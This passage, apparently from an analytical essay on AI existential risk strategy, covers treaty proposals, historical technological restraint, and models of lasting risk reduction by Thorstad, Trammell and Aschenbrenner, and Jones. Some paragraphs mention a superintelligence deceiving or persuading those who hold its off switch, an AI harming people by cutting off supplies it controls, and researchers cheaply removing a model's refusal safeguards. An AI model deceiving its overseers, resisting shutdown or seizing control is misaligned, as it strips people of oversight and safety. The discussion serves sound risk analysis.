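If the deal collapsed, both countries could race faster than before, because they would have built more data centres in the meantime. The planners therefore want each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's, or the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The aim, as in Jervis's work on the security dilemma, is to make being cheated less disastrous. It is unclear whether an American president would agree to put the country's best computers next door to China.

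Plan A also asks companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Each country would then see the other's precautions as well as its abilities, and could respond if the other cut those precautions. In the race model, knowing more about rivals' abilities usually increases the danger, but the teams in that model learn only about ability and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

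A stricter proposal would stop all research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) set out such a proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist. If they are right, motives are the main obstacle for now.

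*Introducing Plan A* warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that needs a data centre the size of a city today may one day need only the equipment of a university. Anyone could then hide a dangerous project, and no inspection could rule one out. A lack of will today can therefore become a technical problem later. If governments changed their minds in ten years, they might no longer have the means to act.

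### Technologies people have left alone

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the common assumption that somebody will build any technology that is possible and useful. She lists many technologies that people have slowed down or barely pursued despite their value, including nuclear power, gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) and human cloning. The genetic modification of people is her most relevant example for rivalry. A country might gain an advantage over others by making its citizens healthier or more intelligent, yet hardly any country tries, and a treaty isn't the reason.

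She also questions whether AI is really an arms race. A country that wins an ordinary arms race is safer than the loser. But if building a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, even a selfish government has no reason to want to be first. This argument persuades only people who believe in the danger, so a government that thinks the risk is 1% may still decide to race.

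The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has also collected cases of technologies that states could have built but didn't. Such cases are easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built leaves no physical remains and few records. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that a small number of hydrogen bombs salted with cobalt could make the whole world uninhabitable. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that, as far as anyone knows, no country has made such a bomb.

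Whether past restraint is a good precedent for AI depends on why people held back. A cobalt bomb would be of little use to a government that wanted to survive the war, so governments lost little by giving it up. Genetic modification is a better precedent because it could be valuable, but the benefits would take decades to arrive and many people find the idea repugnant. AI produces revenue within months, and hundreds of millions of people already like using it.

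One person's restraint also rarely stops a project. Nielsen gives the example of Joseph Rotblat, the only physicist to leave the American atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. Rotblat knew that leaving would not affect whether the Allies built or used the weapon. He had far more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear dangers.

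### Why AI may be harder to restrain

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that every condition that made it possible to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is less favourable for AI. A country that gives up nerve gas still has other weapons, but one that gives up advanced AI might lose new medicines, economic growth and military power together, because the same systems can provide all of them. Nothing could replace AI the way other chemicals replaced CFCs. Dasdan also thinks that entering AI development costs little and that compliance with limits on it is impossible to verify.

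His main real-world evidence is the war in Ukraine. Despite international talks on limiting such weapons, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is a good example of what governments do when fighting for survival, but it is weaker evidence about two countries that are at peace and trade with each other.

Dasdan also constructs an index on which controlling transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons. The index depends on judgements about how strongly each of five conditions applies, so it is better to look at the conditions themselves. Two of his claims seem too strong for the present. Entering the AI business is not cheap, at least at the top, where one company has promised to spend $895 billion on computing. And data centres that use as much electricity as a city are easier to find than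 a laboratory making anthrax. He may still be right about the future, for the reason *Introducing Plan A* gives.

The argument about profit is the most convincing, but it applies mainly to a complete halt. A slowdown would leave companies with plenty to sell. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI never improved again, today's systems would change the world over 20 years as much as the internet did. Under Plan A, he expects economies to double as often as once a year. That forecast is extremely speculative, but his more modest claim about today's systems is plausible. A treaty could therefore leave companies with much of what they want, though not the chance to beat everyone else.

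### Would aligned AI still be dangerous?

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that most of the danger from AI might remain even if rivals made peace and researchers solved alignment. He thinks the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it, and that the risk of the machines escaping control is secondary.

Nielsen first argues that a deep understanding of the world can always serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped scientists develop modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. An AI that understood biology well enough to design new treatments could also design new diseases. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that removed much of this protection from a freely available model for a few hundred dollars. Armed forces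 and some companies would also have reasons to build systems without such limits.

Nielsen thinks the profit motive will lead companies to pay for some kinds of safety without any law. Airlines lose customers when planes crash, so flying has become far safer. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, quickly learned racial slurs from its users, and the embarrassment gave other developers a reason to find ways of preventing such behaviour. Much alignment research is good for business because customers want systems that follow instructions.

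Alignment research makes AI more useful and speeds up its development, which brings forward the discovery of dangerous technologies. Companies have much less reason to pay for protection against harm that arrives late or falls on strangers. Nielsen compares the problem to fire. People protect houses with safer materials, alarms and building codes, at a cost to the United States of more than $300 billion a year, rather than trying to make matches that can't burn houses down. He thinks alignment research by itself is like working on the matches.

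Readers of Nielsen's 2025 essay raised several objections. One suggested that developers could train an AI never to invent technologies that human institutions couldn't handle. People often see such dangers early, as they have with mirror life, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. But this approach would work only if every powerful system were trained this way. Another reader argued that the defences Nielsen prefers would protect the world only for a time, whereas an aligned superintelligence might protect it permanently. That would require giving one system enormous power, which governments would surely resist.

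His claim that losing control of AI is just a special case of the wider problem faces another objection. An AI wouldn't need to discover a terrible new weapon to harm people if they had already put it in charge of their robots, power stations and farms, because it could stop supplying what they need. Alignment research, unlike a fire code, addresses that danger directly.

One AI system can be safe even if somebody else builds another that isn't, so Nielsen goes too far when he calls the idea of a powerful and stably aligned system an oxymoron. His argument is strongest when many people have access to powerful systems, because keeping all of them safe is then a weakest-link problem, like screening DNA orders. The argument would be much weaker if a few closely watched data centres held all the powerful systems, but whoever ran those data centres would have a worrying amount of power.

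Nielsen is also cautious about attributing people's opinions on AI risk to self-interest. He finds it too glib to say that those who dismiss the danger want to get rich, or that those who warn of it want attention or donations. Many of those who worry about AI have given up fortunes, and those who don't worry have far more interest in staying alive than in making money. He thinks most of them sincerely disagree, though he adds that money and status draw people towards beliefs that suit the industry.

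### Is the whole problem human frailty?

Some critics go further and deny that superintelligence deserves special attention, because the real danger is that people will use AI carelessly, foolishly or maliciously. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this reasoning step by step:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
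2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. They already have other good reasons to do that.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

"Frailty" here covers ignorance and bias as well as selfishness and recklessness, and it includes the failings of organisations. The argument is therefore broader than the argument from motives. It also applies, for example, to a regulator who wants to prevent an accident but doesn't understand the technology.

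Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people behaved better, but they don't think this is a reason to neglect the study of AI takeover. People may have to study a takeover to find out which human weaknesses would lead to one. They also doubt that behaving better would always reduce the risk, because several researchers working separately might each do something harmless that becomes dangerous only when somebody combines the results.

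The race model is an even clearer counterexample. Its teams make no mistakes in reasoning and know exactly what risks they are taking, yet two of them face a 50% chance of disaster. A defender of the argument could call this a collective frailty and say that whoever combined the harmless results was careless. But if every bad outcome counts as frailty, the first step is true of all technology and we learn nothing about AI from it. The argument from motives can become uninformative in the same way if every failure to act counts as a motive.

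People may also be unable to correct their weaknesses in time. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there will be only one chance, people can't wait to learn from experience.

A related argument is that people will have many opportunities to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Others add that people could refuse to give an AI weapons, keep control of its power supply, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think that opportunities to stop a superintelligence after it is built are unreliable, because it could probably persuade or deceive the people in charge of the switch. Pinker's advice is much better, and a unified humanity could follow it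 easily, but rival companies and governments could follow it only if each believed that the others would too, or thought the danger so great that winning wasn't worth it.

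## Does a reduction in risk last?

A government that decides not to build a dangerous technology this year can change its mind next year. As long as desire, fear or profit gives people a reason to do things that cause a risk, somebody has to work every year to keep that risk low.

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The risk over a century is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A treaty that halved the annual risk for ten years and then lapsed would lower this only to 9.1%. If it stayed in force for the whole century, the risk would be 4.9%.

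| What happens to the annual risk | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| It halves for ten years | 9.1% | 63% |
| It halves for a century | 4.9% | 61% |
| It halves permanently | 4.9% | 39% |
| It halves now and again every century | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Even halving the risk permanently only postpones the catastrophe. For humanity to have a good chance of surviving for a very long time, the risk must keep falling.

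Some reductions in risk need little upkeep. Governments could stop vaccinating against smallpox once they had eradicated it, and astronomers who know an asteroid's path can often rule out an impact for a century. Arms control needs much more upkeep, as the expiry of New START showed. But technical fixes don't always last longer than changes in behavior. Developers have to keep updating DNA-screening software, whereas Chinese families who gave up footbinding had no reason to resume it.

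### A simple model of the future

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a model of how the value of reducing risk today depends on the risks that come later. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses it to challenge the idea that reducing existential risk is vastly more important than anything else. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the risk in every century is the same, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

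v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk from 20% to 10%, but the risk in every later century stays at 20%. Surviving this century is worth five centuries, made up of this one and an expected four more. Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points is therefore worth 0.1 × 5, or half a century. If the risk were 2% per century and people cut this century's to 1%, survival would be worth 50 centuries but would become only one percentage point more likely, so the gain would again be half a century. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, so even removing the risk completely is worth only one extra century.

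In the simple model, reducing the risk by ten percentage points is worth only half a century because, with a risk of 20% per century, something else would probably kill everyone fairly soon. Matheny's estimate for asteroids assumed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years, or 16,000 centuries. On that assumption, the same reduction would be worth 1,600 centuries.

Thorstad concludes that pessimists undermine their own case. A high risk shortens the future they hope to save, even though it also seems to make reducing the risk more urgent. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only six months if it starts at 20%.

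A reduction in risk is worth more if it lasts. Cutting a risk of 20% per century by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if the cut lasts for one century, and five-ninths of a century if it lasts forever. Cutting the same risk by nine-tenths is worth 0.9 centuries if the cut lasts for one century, and 45 centuries, or 50 times as much, if it lasts forever.

Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worthwhile because they benefit people alive now, whatever happens later. A treaty that halves the risk for ten years still protects the people alive during those years.

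### The time of perils

The results change if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought many civilisations might discover how to destroy themselves before they learned restraint.

Suppose existential risk is 20% in this century and the next, then falls to 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, after which it would last another 999 centuries on average. The cut is therefore worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%.

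The table shows how many centuries the same cut is worth under other assumptions.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The largest values require the risk to fall to a two-thousandth of its present level within two centuries. Thorstad thinks this probably won't happen. If new technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse.

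Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by so much or so quickly. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole might acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of humanity's interest in survival, so survival would matter at most 20 times as much to the government of a united world. He also doubts that voters would put up with a government much more patient than they are.

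The reply about unity overlooks that a united world would also have no rival to arm against. Thorstad's objections mainly show that nobody has made a good case for a short time of perils, which is weaker than showing that no such period will occur.

### Could growth make people safer?

Some economists think that a country's pollution rises as it industrialises and falls once it is rich, because people who are already comfortable will give up more for clean air. They call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that existential risk may follow the same path.

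In their model, better technology lets people consume more but also makes the world more dangerous. People can lower the danger by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky product or paying for disease surveillance. In the version they simulate,

annual risk = a constant × A × x²

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. If technology doubles and people keep everything, the risk doubles. If they keep only half, they consume as much as before and the risk halves.

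A poor society gives up none of its goods for safety, because it badly needs them and has less to lose. As it gets richer, extra goods matter less and survival matters more, so it gives up a growing share. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls towards zero. The simulation gives humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. That figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve clear.

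The result depends on several conditions:

- Safety measures must be able to outpace the danger, so that people can lower the risk without becoming poorer.
- Each doubling of consumption must add less to people's wellbeing than the last one did. If each adds the same amount, the risk still falls, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.
- Governments must choose something close to the best balance between consumption and safety, though they needn't care much about distant generations.
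- Growth must continue. If it stops while existing technology is still dangerous, the risk never falls to zero and catastrophe is only a matter of time.

Faster growth can then make people safer by shortening the dangerous period. If humanity faces a century of 0.1% annual risk, getting through it in 50 years instead lowers the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%, as halving the annual risk would.

This works only if the danger comes from having a technology rather than from inventing it. Suppose the future holds ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is 9.6% whether scientists do them in ten years or a hundred. If rushing doubled the risk of each, the total would be 18%. In a later version of their paper, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that faster growth can increase this kind of risk. They still conclude that the growth rate with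 the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

It also matters which technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves at a fixed pace, so faster growth in everything else outpaces it and makes catastrophe certain.

Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's original model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists worry mainly about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. In the newer model, the danger comes from technology, which largely answers this objection. His other main objection is harder to answer. Safety is a global public good, so countries will probably spend too little on it, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, agree that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. They add that a powerful AI might have its values fixed before anyone realised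 that growth was becoming dangerous, and then never spend enough on safety.

Countries may not fear each other less as they get richer, either. A comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that a country afraid of being conquered may spend heavily on dangerous weapons at any level of consumption. The history of nuclear weapons fits this. The world's arsenals grew for decades while the superpowers got richer, and shrank fastest once the superpowers stopped expecting to fight each other. Growth therefore seems more likely to bring lasting safety from pollution or careless laboratories than from rivalry between states.

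### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones assumes the opposite, that the danger ends when society stops using the technology. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the level of income already reached.

The best time to stop the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or 6 times a year's consumption. In his model, society should keep the AI running until that ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If each doubling of consumption adds as much wellbeing as the last, one doubling raises the ratio only from 6 to 6.7. If extra consumption loses value faster, as in the middle row of the table, one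 doubling raises it from 6 to 13.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of AI growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds the same) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Faster | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Faster still | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on them. Jones's society is cautious when extra consumption loses value quickly, which is also the condition that makes lasting safety possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

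In a second model, the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it, and the acceptable risk is much higher if the AI also lengthens lives. In the middle case, a society that expected 10% growth should accept a risk of about 5%, and even unlimited consumption would justify only 7%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the society should accept a 29% risk. Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse, as many do, should accept less risk.

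Whether Jones or Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about stopping depends on whether the dangerous technology already exists. An unbuilt superintelligence can't hurt anyone, so a permanent halt to research would work for as long as everyone kept to it. Nuclear weapons already exist, and they would stay dangerous even if all research ended tomorrow.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also treats the danger from AI as temporary: it arrives once, usually after about ten years, and never returns. For someone whose life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American output per person. This is why Jones's model justifies spending a large share of GDP. But Gilson (2026) reports that in about a third of the model's 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk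 was negligible or the spending wouldn't reduce it. If the danger came back every decade, the spending would have to continue.

### Where lasting safety might come from

The most familiar proposal is to build stronger institutions. Thorstad accepts that they could reduce risk for several centuries, but doubts that any founded today will still be working in a million years. Suppose an institution halves a 0.1% annual risk but has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and nobody rebuilds it. It would operate for an average of about 43 of the next 100 years, and the risk over the century would be about 7.5%, compared with 4.9% if the institution lasted throughout. Making it more durable could be worth as much as making it stronger. People can also replace institutions that fail, so no single one has to last forever.

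Sagan thought settling other planets was a matter of survival, and Milan Ćirković thinks it is the only way to survive in the long run. If each of ten planets had an independent 20% chance of losing its people in a given century, the chance of all ten losing their people would be about 1 in 10 million. But if there were also a 1% chance of a disaster that reached every planet, the total risk would be at least 1%, however many planets were settled. Settlement would protect people very well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole.

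Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth, and thinks a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars too. Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, people in distant star systems might have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere. But humanity won't be spread that widely for many thousands of years, so settlement can't make the time of perils short. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) observes that new existential risks seem to keep appearing, and argues that dealing with them one at a time won't be enough.

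A single dominant authority, perhaps using a superintelligence, could act much sooner. It could end arms races, inspect every laboratory and stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside because it raises too many other questions about AI.

But such an authority could itself be the catastrophe. The article *AI acceleration* describes Ord's idea of a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. This would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In the Australian Treasury lecture, the minister warns that a government or company with superintelligence might gain such an advantage that elections, competition and diplomacy could no longer check it.

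Suppose the authority removed every other existential risk but had a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. That would seem worth accepting if the alternative were a constant risk of 0.1% a year, which adds up to 63% over 1,000 years. But if people could halve the annual risk immediately, and then halve it again every century, their total risk would never go above 10%, and the authority would leave them no safer. The case for the authority therefore depends on being very pessimistic about every gentler method.

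It is also hard to make such an authority both safe and permanent. Regular elections would make a lasting tyranny less likely, but would also let a later government abandon the policies that kept everyone alive.
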